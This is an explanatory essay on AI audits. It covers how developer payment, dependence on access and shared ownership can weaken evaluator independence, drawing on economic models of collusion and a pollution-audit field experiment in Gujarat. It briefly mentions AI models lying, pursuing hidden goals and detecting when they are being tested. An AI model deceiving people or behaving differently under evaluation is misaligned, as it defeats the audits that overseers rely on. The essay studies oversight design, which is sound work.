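# AI developers and their auditors: how payment and shared ownership weaken oversight

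## What an AI audit is and how an auditor loses independence

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or the company that builds it, by an outsider who reports the findings to others. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models that write software, look for security holes and answer questions about biology. The public has few ways to check these companies' safety claims, and outside auditors exist to check them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

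The difficult word in that pledge is "independent", because developers usually pick their own auditors. Some auditors take fees from the developers they examine, and some share owners, donors or former staff with them. The question is whether such ties make auditors lenient, and if so, how.

### What the auditor examines

The most familiar kind of AI audit tests the model itself. Evaluators, the organisations that test AI models or a developer's safety practices, give the model questions or scenarios and score its responses. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do.

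When a developer finds a dangerous capability in a model, it usually adds safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests or putting filters around it. An auditor of safeguards tests them by trying to get answers the model is supposed to withhold.

An audit also examines the developer's practices, including how it protects the model from theft, how it uses unreleased models inside the company, and who decides on a release and on what evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put great weight on these practices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines "frontier" models as those no more than a year behind the best. They point out that a model can do harm without ever leaving the company that made it, and that a test of the public product will miss this.

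Audits of whole companies are still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current work at the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. They judge the top two levels infeasible for now, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Today's auditors therefore depend on the developer for much of their evidence, even when someone else pays them.

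### Who does the examining

The people with the most freedom to raise concerns about an AI model often have the least access to it. Bogen stresses this trade-off in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, where she arranges assessors on a scale from developers' own staff to researchers with no contract, after her team reviewed many assessment efforts. Staff who test their employer's models before release see everything and can fix problems early, but the employer decides what the public hears. Hired evaluators bring methods and specialist knowledge that the developer may lack, but their contract may limit what they can share and when. Researchers with no contract can say what they like, but they may never see the technical details they need or be able to check that the data they receive are accurate.

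A government institute is hard to place on that scale. Taxpayers fund it, so a developer cannot retaliate by cutting its income. But unless the law compels access, the institute also needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and it answers to ministers who may want the industry to grow.

These are the evaluators that matter most here:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own.
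- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden goals.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds tools for studying how models behave.
- Goodfire, a San Francisco company, works on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations.
- Faculty is a British AI company that belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models.

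*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more auditing, and its nearly fifty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that could benefit from it.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

Accounting scholars have worked on auditor independence for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. George Botic, a board member of the American body that oversees company auditors (the PCAOB), quoted the definition in a speech, PCAOB's *Audit Quality in a Changing World* (2025). He thinks it too narrow, and would also count how the auditor carried out the work and what came of it. For the question of independence its great merit is that it splits into two factors:

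quality = P(auditor finds the breach) × P(auditor reports it, given that it found it)

Expertise raises the first factor. Independence raises the second.

Suppose one new AI model in five has a dangerous flaw, and evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there. The figures are invented. The last column gives the chance that a model has a flaw when the evaluator reported none.

| Evaluator | Finds the flaw | Reports it once found | Quality | Flaw despite a clean report |
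| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate skill, independent | 40% | 90% | 36% | 14% |
| High skill, independent | 80% | 90% | 72% | 7% |
| High skill, tied to the developer | 80% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| Low skill, fairly independent | 30% | 80% | 24% | 16% |

Doubling the evaluator's skill doubles quality, from 36% to 72%. If the skilled evaluator then becomes reluctant to report flaws, quality falls to 24%, below that of the less skilled evaluator who reports flaws freely. A clean report from the reluctant evaluator lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 16%.

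The tied expert and the honest beginner in the bottom two rows miss the same share of flaws, so nobody can tell them apart by counting misses. A bad record therefore doesn't prove that an auditor lacks independence. To prove that, someone has to find out what the auditor knew, or see whether its reports change when the tie changes but its skill stays the same.

In AI the first factor is low for reasons unrelated to honesty. Several researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, and evaluators worry that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Evaluators may also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard among evaluators describes 20 or more as often necessary. A developer that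 allows only four days makes an unwelcome finding less likely, even if it doesn't pressure the evaluator about what to write.

The two factors also overlap, because an auditor who would rather not find a problem can look less hard. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) described a model in which an audit fails either because the auditor gathered too little evidence or because the report hides what the auditor found, and named the prospect of further lucrative work as a leading motive for hiding it. The same motive could plausibly lead an auditor to gather too little evidence, which is much easier to excuse than hiding a finding.

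### From bribery to honest bias

Bribery is the crudest reason an auditor might keep quiet about a flaw it has found. The developer gives the auditor money or a favour, outside the contract, in return for a particular finding. Explicit collusion needs no extra payment, because the two sides agree to report a failed test as "inconclusive" and the auditor keeps the client. Both leave traces because people have to communicate, so an investigator who can demand bank records and messages has a fair chance of proving them. The parties know they are doing wrong, so fines, prosecution and protection for whistleblowers can deter them.

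Tacit collusion leaves no direct evidence because the two sides never make an agreement. An evaluator notices that developers rehire evaluators who write mild reports, so it tones down its next one. The developer renews the contract without having asked for anything, and each side gains from the other's restraint. Proof has to come from patterns, such as an auditor reporting more harshly once somebody else chooses and pays it, or a second party repeating the measurement (a "backcheck") and getting a worse result. There is no agreement to punish, but changing what each side stands to gain might help, for example by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer or by fixing the fee and the term in advance.

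An unconsciously biased auditor believes its own report. AI evaluation leaves a lot of room for this bias because evaluators must decide how many attempts the model gets at a task, whether a failed run shows a weak model or a broken test, and whether an odd answer counts as deception. An evaluator who wishes the developer well may decide each of these in the developer's favour and still believe the evaluation was careful and fair.

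From the reports alone, this kind of bias looks just like tacit collusion. An experiment can separate them by giving people the same evidence, assigning them at random to one side or the other, and rewarding them only for accuracy. If the two sides' judgements still differ, the threat of a fine will not help much, since people who think they are complying see nothing to correct. Better remedies would be scoring rules that the evaluator fixes before seeing any results, or a second grader who doesn't know whose model produced the answers.

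A regulator could therefore stamp out every bribe in the industry and leave tacit collusion and honest bias where they were.

### The ties that create a motive

A client has little hold over an auditor once it has paid for a single job, but much more when there is repeat business. *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises DeAngelo's account, in which auditors bid below cost to win a client and earn the money back in later years. An auditor who is unexpectedly dismissed loses those later earnings above cost, which economists call a quasi-rent. Simunic and Stein were not persuaded by every step, and noted that nobody had shown empirically that auditors' costs fall with experience of a client in the way DeAngelo assumed.

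An auditor that takes no fee can still lose independence if it relies on developers for access to unreleased models, because its work would be much less valuable without that access. METR says that it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees beyond free use of their products. But NPR reported that METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial".

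Ownership can weaken an auditor's independence indirectly. The same investor may hold shares in the auditor and the developer, or the auditor's parent company may do other business with the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, while a different part of Anthropic was already working with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. Botic warned of a related problem in accounting, where private-equity investors, who buy into firms to sell at a profit, could push those firms to put earnings ahead of audit quality.

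Nonprofit evaluators have donors instead of shareholders, and a donor may own part of a developer or be close to the people who run it. An evaluator's employee may also have come from the developer or hope to work there next, which is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

### Capture

Government overseers can lose their independence too. Economists usually discuss this problem in connection with governments and call it capture, meaning that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the standard reference, argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state can coerce people, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A company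 with a lot at stake in a rule will fight for it, with little opposition from voters who stand to lose a few dollars and won't even read it.

One of Stigler's tests concerned American limits on truck weight in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were longer, and trucks threatened the railways least on long hauls. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, question how much Stigler's evidence on truck weight limits proves. Thinly populated states have long railway hauls, but heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only about the public might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler overstated the power of business, as the deregulation of American airlines and trucking a few years later suggested. Political scientists had described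 regulatory capture before Stigler, who never used the phrase.

His practical advice carries over best to AI. He thought that scolding railway regulators for favouring railways was pointless, and that the way to change their conduct was to reward them on some basis unrelated to their services to the railways. An AI evaluator has no power to coerce anyone, so the parallel is loose, but the advice applies to any overseer whose income, access or next job depends on the company under review.

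An auditor can also be captured without publishing a dishonest report. Suppose an institute stops asking how a developer uses its unreleased models because the developer always refuses to say. Every report the institute publishes may be accurate, but it will never write the most important one, on how the developer uses those models.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence is a state of mind that nobody can inspect, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, set two tests for it. Under the SEC's *Final Rule* on auditor independence, an auditor can fail "in fact" if there is direct evidence of bias. It can also fail in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it was not capable of "objective and impartial judgment" (quoted in Center for Audit Quality, 2021). The Code of Federal Regulations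 (2021) therefore restricts financial, employment and business relationships between auditor and client, without requiring proof that any of them has compromised an audit.

An honest auditor can fail the appearance test. Jere Francis (2000), an accounting professor, sent the SEC a study he wrote with J. Kenneth Reynolds on how local offices of the five largest accounting firms treated the clients they depended on most. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, those that made up the largest share of an office's business were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Francis and Reynolds attribute this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, which they think outweighed the fee. They did not have data on fees, so they estimated each client's importance from its sales. The result also comes from an industry where, by their estimate, a lawsuit over a 10% fall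 in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any of the five firms. AI evaluators probably don't face a comparable risk.

A biased auditor can also pass the test, since real readers know much less than the SEC's well-informed investor. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency about evaluations is "quite poor overall right now". Several evaluators have adopted a standard, AEF-1, that covers testing conditions and conflicts of interest, but adoption is voluntary.

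## Economic models of auditors paid or owned by the firm they audit

Economists have modelled an auditor's choice whether to report something its client would rather hide. These models help identify when the auditor gains by staying silent, and therefore which remedies could work in principle. They can't establish how often auditors stay silent.

### Three parties and a secret

Much of this work builds on Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986. In his model, a principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In the AI case, the principal might be a regulator or the public, the agent a developer, and the supervisor an evaluator.

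The agent always knows whether the job is easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes finds out and otherwise learns nothing. The principal sees only the output and the supervisor's report.

An agent with an easy job can slack off, produce only what a hard job would have yielded, and blame the circumstances. A principal who can't tell whether the job was easy has to pay the agent extra to produce more. Economists call this extra pay an information rent, and the agent loses it if the supervisor proves that the job was easy.

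So the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to stay silent. The supervisor can't forge evidence in this model, but it can easily hide evidence and report that it found nothing. Since that report is sometimes true, the principal can't treat it as proof of collusion.

Suppose the rent is $10m (all dollar amounts in these examples are invented). If the supervisor earns the same salary whatever it reports, almost any bribe will tempt it, and the agent would pay up to $10m for its silence. To prevent the deal, the principal must make reporting proof worth at least $10m more to the supervisor than reporting "nothing found".

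For AI, the agent's secret would be a dangerous flaw, and the rent would be what the developer gains by releasing the model without fixing it. That gain could be much larger than an evaluator's income, which makes the condition hard to meet.

### Regulators and the cost of influence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), the working paper that became a well-known 1991 article, applies this model to a regulated monopoly. The firm knows its own costs, a government agency may learn them, and Congress depends on the agency for information. An efficient firm wants to appear inefficient because Congress will then let it keep more money.

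Their main addition is that influence is wasteful. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and a lavish dinner is worth less to the official than it costs the company. To give the agency a benefit worth $1, the firm must spend $(1 + λ), where λ (lambda) measures the waste. The agency stays honest if

(1 + λ) × (its pay for proof − its pay for "nothing found") ≥ the firm's stake in silence

With a stake of $10m and λ = 1, the firm can give the auditor at most $5m of benefit, so a $5m reward is enough to keep the auditor honest. Ethics laws that make favours riskier or more awkward raise λ and so lower the reward needed.

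Congress can also reduce the firm's stake. Laffont and Tirole found that the best policy combines a reward for the agency with weaker incentives for the firm to cut its costs, because an efficient firm then gains less from being mistaken for an inefficient one. This sacrifices some efficiency. An AI regulator could perhaps do something similar by first responding to a bad finding with a repair and a retest instead of a ban, so the developer would have less reason to hide the finding.

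They consider cash bribes rare and put more weight on the hope of a later job in the industry, on personal friendships, and on companies not criticising an agency's management in public. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers who controlled contractors too strictly might damage their chances of a second career. Economists often treat later industry jobs and bribes as substitutes. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a dynamic model to examine how the two differ.

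In this model, Congress's best policy makes bribery pointless, so nobody pays a bribe. But Congress must still pay rewards and accept some lost efficiency to prevent it. Laffont and Tirole borrow Tirole's image of an iceberg, with actual collusion at the tip and the rules designed to prevent it under the water. An absence of known bribes is therefore weak evidence that the threat of bribery is small.

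A rival interest group may not stop the agency from hiding what it knows. Laffont and Tirole added environmentalists, who suffer from the firm's output, to their model and found that the two groups' pressures on the agency added up instead of cancelling. An uninformed Congress sets a lower output, so the environmentalists also gain when the agency hides information. Giving them more influence increased the firm's rent. The result depends on the assumption that Congress can't shut the firm down, but it suggests that a group opposed to the industry is a good check on an auditor only if the group gains from disclosure.

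### A second auditor as a check

A principal can send in a second auditor instead of rewarding the first. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. It finds that the best contract may involve sending in the external auditor at random, which saves most of the expense while leaving the internal auditor unsure whether anyone will check its work.

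They also found that harsh penalties for the manager have a drawback, because the more he stands to lose from an honest report, the larger the bribe he will offer. Suppose he gains $10m from a cover-up and random external audits expose one cover-up in ten. He would pay up to $9m for the internal auditor's silence, since it would protect him nine times in ten. A $90m fine on an auditor caught hiding a finding would offset that bribe. If the manager also faced a $20m penalty when exposed, he would pay up to $27m, and the fine on the auditor would have to rise to $270m. A government that toughens penalties for AI developers without protecting the evaluators could make collusion harder to prevent.

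The assumption that external auditors never collude matters a great deal here, because a second evaluator that hopes for the developer's next contract has much the same incentive to collude as the first.

Preventing all collusion may also cost more than it is worth. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal who knows that some auditors are honest by nature but can't tell which. To deter the dishonest ones, the principal must pay every auditor a reward for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. It could instead tolerate some collusion and accept weaker deterrence. That may be sensible when the worst outcome is an inflated expense account, but it is much less attractive when an auditor might hide evidence that an AI model could help someone attack a power grid.

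In all these models, the supervisor hides what it finds. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a supervisor who takes the agent's money to stop looking. The paper shows that the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion when monitoring is likely to produce information at a low cost. Evaluating an AI model is slow and expensive, and the results are uncertain, so this finding probably doesn't apply to AI audits.

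### Silence without a bribe

No court will enforce a bribe, and either side can cheat the other. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, therefore asked whether an auditor would hide findings if nobody could pay it to do so. He also objected that the earlier models imply auditors should earn bonuses for reporting bad news, whereas real auditors mostly receive a flat fee and face the threat of a lawsuit.

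In his model a manager wants to keep a project going whether it is good or bad. The shareholders would close a bad project, but they depend on an auditor to tell them. The auditor earns a quasi-rent from this client (more than it could earn elsewhere), and the manager can dismiss it. That is enough for the auditor to keep quiet under four conditions:

- The auditor and the manager expect to go on working together.
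- The manager can credibly threaten dismissal.
- Shareholders don't read a dismissal as proof that the project is bad.
- Dismissal would cost the auditor its future quasi-rents.

The third condition matters because the manager would gain nothing from dismissing an auditor if every dismissal looked like a cover-up. In Acemoglu's model, auditors have other duties, such as detecting internal fraud, and sometimes fail at them, so shareholders can't tell whether a dismissed auditor was incompetent or too honest. An AI developer could similarly say it dropped an evaluator because of the evaluator's price, scheduling or computer security, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

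He also distinguished hard evidence, which anyone can verify, from soft evidence, which depends on the auditor's opinion. In his model, auditors can hide only soft evidence. Much of what an AI evaluator finds is soft, such as a judgement that an odd answer was deceptive.

This is tacit collusion with the steps written out.

### A condition for reporting

A simplified version of Acemoglu's condition takes only a few lines. An auditor has found a flaw and must decide whether to report it. Five quantities matter:

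- **s** is the chance that a hidden finding later comes to light.
- **L** is what the auditor loses if it does, including fines, damages and lost business.
- **k** is the chance that reporting costs the auditor this client.
- **q** is the yearly quasi-rent from the client.
- **d** is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year.

Silence has an expected cost of s × L. Reporting risks the quasi-rent of every future year. Next year's is worth qd today, the following year's qd², and so on. The endless series qd + qd² + qd³ + … adds up to qd/(1 − d), and the auditor loses it with probability k. A self-interested auditor therefore reports if

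sL ≥ k × q × d/(1 − d)

With the illustrative values s = 0.05, L = $100m, k = 0.5, q = $2m and d = 0.9, which describe no real evaluator, the left side is 0.05 × $100m = $5m. On the right, d/(1 − d) is 9, so the client's future business is worth 9 × $2m = $18m, and multiplying by k gives $9m. The auditor stays silent because $5m is less than $9m.

The possible loss of $100m is more than five times the value of the client, but the auditor stays silent because that loss is unlikely and dismissal is more likely.

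Reformers can change each quantity separately. Backchecks that raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 9% would make the auditor indifferent between reporting and keeping quiet, as would raising its loss from exposure to $180m. If dismissal became difficult, so that k fell below about 28%, the auditor would report. An auditor whose contract could last at most seven more years would also report, because it would have less future income to protect, but with eight years left it would keep quiet.

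A bonus of $4m for each reported flaw would also close the gap. Acemoglu preferred fines when the auditor already earns more from the client than it could elsewhere, because a fine comes out of that surplus, whereas a bonus adds to it.

The condition leaves out two limits on fines. An auditor can't lose more than it has, so for a small nonprofit, L may be far below the fine a court could impose. A court also may not be able to tell a flaw that an honest auditor missed from one that an auditor hid. When Acemoglu assumed that auditors dislike risk and could report bad news without proof, legal liability only made auditing more expensive, because auditors wanted compensation for the risk of being sued. When he assumed that they needed evidence to report bad news, a moderate level of liability worked best.

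The quantities also depend on one another. Acemoglu considered a case where the manager can bring in a replacement before the shareholders decide. If the replacement will report the same flaw, the manager gains nothing by dismissing the first auditor, so k falls to zero and the auditor loses nothing by being honest. If the replacement will keep quiet, the threat of dismissal works and the first auditor keeps quiet too. Either outcome can persist under the same fines and fees. An auditor's honesty then depends on what it expects its competitors to do, which is an argument for binding all evaluators to one standard instead of trusting each to resist pressure alone.

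The condition leaves out conscience. In the example, an auditor that would give up $4m to avoid hiding a flaw will report it, and many people would give up a lot to avoid hiding something dangerous. The condition also leaves out honest bias, because it assumes that the auditor knows it has found a flaw.

The model also doesn't include values for q and k. An outsider can perhaps estimate q from a contract, but k is the auditor's guess about how the client will react. In the example, halving k would lead the auditor to report.

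For an evaluator that takes no fee, q can stand for the yearly value of access to the developer's unreleased models.

### Adding a shared owner

If a government fund pays the auditor and the developer has no say in hiring it, the developer can no longer threaten to dismiss it. Then k = 0, so the right side of the condition is zero and the auditor reports.

Now give the auditor an owner that also holds shares in the developer. The owner loses money if the report hurts the developer, and an auditor that serves its owner will take this into account. Let w be the weight it gives to a dollar of the developer's profit compared with a dollar of its own, and D the developer's net loss from disclosure now. The condition becomes

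sL ≥ k × q × d/(1 − d) + wD

With w = 0.01 and D = $1bn, the new term is $10m. The auditor stays silent even though the developer pays it nothing.

| Who pays the auditor | Shared owner | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | No | $5m | $9m | Silent |
| Government fund | No | $5m | $0 | Reports |
| Government fund | Yes | $5m | $10m | Silent |
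| Developer | Yes | $5m | $19m | Silent |

Changing who pays the auditor therefore leaves the problem of shared ownership in place, and separating the owners still leaves the auditor dependent on fees. Shared ownership is enough to bias the auditor even if it counts each dollar the developer loses as only one cent of its own, because the developer's loss is so much larger than anything the auditor has at stake.

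D is the cost of disclosing a flaw now minus the expected cost of hiding it, since a hidden flaw may come out anyway. Suppose disclosure would cost the developer $1.2bn, and hiding the flaw carries a 5% chance of a scandal costing $4bn. The expected cost of hiding it is $200m, so D is $1bn. If the scandal would cost $30bn, the expected cost of hiding the flaw is $1.5bn and D is negative, so the shared owner would want the auditor to report it. Common ownership is most harmful when the flaw would probably never be discovered, or when most of the damage would fall on people outside the company.

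The weight w comes from the economics of competition. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out a framework for cases in which an investor owns part of two competing firms. It separates the investor's financial interest, meaning its share of each firm's profits, from its control over each firm's decisions. In the formula economists took from this work, a manager acts in the interest of the owners' whole portfolios and gives more weight to owners with more control.

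If one investor controls the auditor, the formula is simple:

w = the investor's share of the developer ÷ the investor's share of the auditor

A parent company that owns all of the auditor and 1% of the developer gives w = 0.01, as in the example. An investor that controls the auditor with only a 40% stake, and also owns 1% of the developer, gives w = 0.025, which raises the wD term from $10m to $25m. The investor bears only 40 cents of each dollar the auditor loses, so it is more willing to sacrifice the auditor's profit to protect the developer's.

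Sharing control reduces the weight. Suppose a second investor owns the other 60% of the auditor and none of the developer, and each has control in proportion to its shares. Then

w = (0.4 × 0.01) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.0077

The wD term is now about $7.7m, still more than the $5m cost of silence.

A developer can also buy a stake in its auditor directly. Hunold and Schluetter examined firms with a stake in their own suppliers or customers, and an auditor is a kind of supplier. They show that if the owner can influence the firm in which it holds a stake, that firm behaves as if it had a financial interest in its owner. A developer that wholly owned its evaluator would value a dollar equally in either company, so w would be 1 and the wD term would be the full $1bn.

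Shared ownership can lead an auditor to protect a developer without any agreement. The auditor's managers can look up who owns their firm and what else those owners hold, and they know who can replace them or set their pay. An owner that keeps the managers who do well for its portfolio and replaces the others will end up with an auditor that protects the developer, even if the owner never mentions the developer to anyone.

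Whether real owners behave like this is much less certain than the algebra suggests. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, describes knowledge of how ownership turns into control as "unsettled", though he helped to write the original framework. O'Brien and Waehrer (2018), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, had already reviewed research on investment funds with minority stakes in competing companies and concluded that the claimed harm to competition was not well established.

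Economists have criticised the formula for giving an investor more influence when the other shareholders are more dispersed. In the earlier example of an investor with 40% of the auditor, replacing the owner of the other 60% with 600 small shareholders raises the weight on the developer's profit from 0.77% to almost 2.5%, although the investor has bought no more shares. The formula assumes that small shareholders have this little power, which may be true.

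The relevant weight is also the one applied by the person who writes the report. If the auditor's managers earn bonuses only on their own firm's profit and the owner never interferes, w could be close to zero despite a large shared stake. The example shows only that a very small weight would be enough.

### The case for reputation

The usual counterargument is that an auditor sells credibility, so a scandal would hurt it far more than losing one client would. Francis and Reynolds gave this explanation for their finding that accounting firms were no more lenient with their largest clients than with others.

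The condition already covers this reply, because L includes the loss of other clients. Suppose an exposed auditor pays no fine but loses all its business. With the earlier numbers, each client is worth $18m, so an auditor with ten such clients would lose $180m if exposed. A 5% chance of exposure has an expected cost of $9m, which gives the auditor just enough reason to report. A global accounting firm with thousands of clients has a much stronger reason to report.

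An AI evaluator may have only a handful of clients. The six companies that signed the White House document in September 2026 include most of the leading American developers. An evaluator that worked for all six on the same terms would risk $5.4m (5% of $108m) by hiding a flaw, but would lose $9m by reporting it. Concern for its reputation therefore wouldn't be enough to make it report the flaw.

Readers of a report want a strict evaluator, but developers choose which evaluator to hire, so a reputation for strictness can also lose an evaluator business. If a harsh report on one developer made each of the other five 20% likely to leave as well, the cost of reporting would rise from $9m to $27m. The reputation argument holds only if readers care so much about an evaluator's record that developers would lose more than they gain by hiring a lenient one.

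Some economists think readers do care enough, at least in finance. Cole and Cooley studied credit-rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower won't repay and usually charge the borrower for the rating. They think an agency's concern for its reputation can keep its ratings sound, and they call much of the regulatory obsession with who pays for ratings "a distraction".

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

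That defence is weaker when readers trust whatever they see. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, working paper 2009, journal article 2012) models a ratings market with two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors discount a rating from an agency with a reason to exaggerate. Naive investors take it at face value, so they will pay more for a bond with a good rating. The bond's seller will share some of that gain with an agency willing to give it a good rating.

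An agency therefore weighs the fee for a generous rating against the expected damage to its reputation. In Bolton and colleagues' theoretical model, agencies inflate ratings more when naive investors are more common or when the expected damage is smaller. They argue that both conditions are more likely in a boom. The model applies to AI evaluation only to the extent that customers and politicians see the words "independently evaluated" and read no further. That seems plausible for many of them, but the model is not evidence of it.

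A later version of the paper identifies three problems that can combine: rating agencies want business, some investors are too trusting, and sellers can choose to buy only the most favourable rating. Bolton and colleagues call the last problem shopping, and it can mislead investors even if no agency lies.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that each honest evaluator has a 20% chance of missing. The developer hires several evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes the most favorable report.

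| Evaluators hired | Chance of at least one clean report |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |

A reader who sees one clean report and doesn't know about the others will greatly underestimate the danger. Every evaluator in the table did its job honestly, so neither fines nor protection from dismissal would help.

Bolton and colleagues found that, under the same rating policy, two competing agencies served investors worse than a monopoly would, because the seller had two chances to get a good rating. In Acemoglu's model, by contrast, more competition among auditors lowers their quasi-rents, so an auditor has less to fear from dismissal and more reason to be honest.

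Competition makes each auditor more willing to report what it finds, but it also gives the client more auditors to choose from and more chances to suppress a bad report. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the client can keep unwelcome reports private. If it can't, having several evaluators is an advantage. In the example with three evaluators, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.8%.

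Bolton and colleagues proposed a remedy along these lines, in which the seller would pay the fee before the agency proposed a rating and the law would require disclosure of every rating the agency produced. The agency would then earn the same fee for a bad rating as for a good one, and the seller couldn't hide the bad one. But the agency would still hope to be hired again. If an AI developer still chooses next year's evaluators, k is above zero, and an evaluator that has already been paid this year can still lose next year's fee.

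## A field experiment on who pays the auditor

Economists have tried several of these remedies together on real auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers stopped about half the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, and had a second party repeat some of the measurements. Auditors at those plants reported far more violations, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

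### How plants used to buy their audits

In 1995 farmers sued the government of Gujarat, India, for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants on top of the regulator's inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

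The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Many of the audits seemed too cheap to be real. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (a little under $500), but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and people at the plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price an auditor could hardly have taken all the required samples. Hardik Shah, an official at the board, told Harvard Kennedy School (2016) that staff suspected some of the auditors but "had no proof". Plant owners also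 thought the audits were useless, and they went to court to end them because the board never acted on the reports, but lost the case.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 entered a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The reformed system differed in four ways:

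- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
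- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the colleges also backchecked some of the other 240 plants near the end of the second year. They didn't warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

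### Reports just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but backchecks of the same plants found that 59% did.

Auditors also tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the dust limit, where backchecks found only 19%. The backchecks would have shown the same bunching if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the government had set the limit where most plants already were. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings that would pass without drawing attention.

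The pattern held across all the pollutants in the study. These percentages follow from the paper's regression estimates for the end of the second year, and "just below" again means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Backchecks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the limit, old system | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| Over the limit, reformed system | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Just below the limit, old system | 36.7% | 9.7% |
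| Just below the limit, reformed system | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Backchecks found more readings over the limit than auditors reported, but the gap shrank from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4, an 81% fall in false reports of compliance. The gap closed completely for air pollutants and fell by about 60% for water pollutants. Some auditors kept bunching their readings below the limit even when they knew a backcheck might follow.

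The 81% is approximate for two reasons. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and when the researchers adjusted for differences between these plants and those that filed, the estimated fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19. The backchecked plants in the old system also weren't a random sample, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors worked in both systems.

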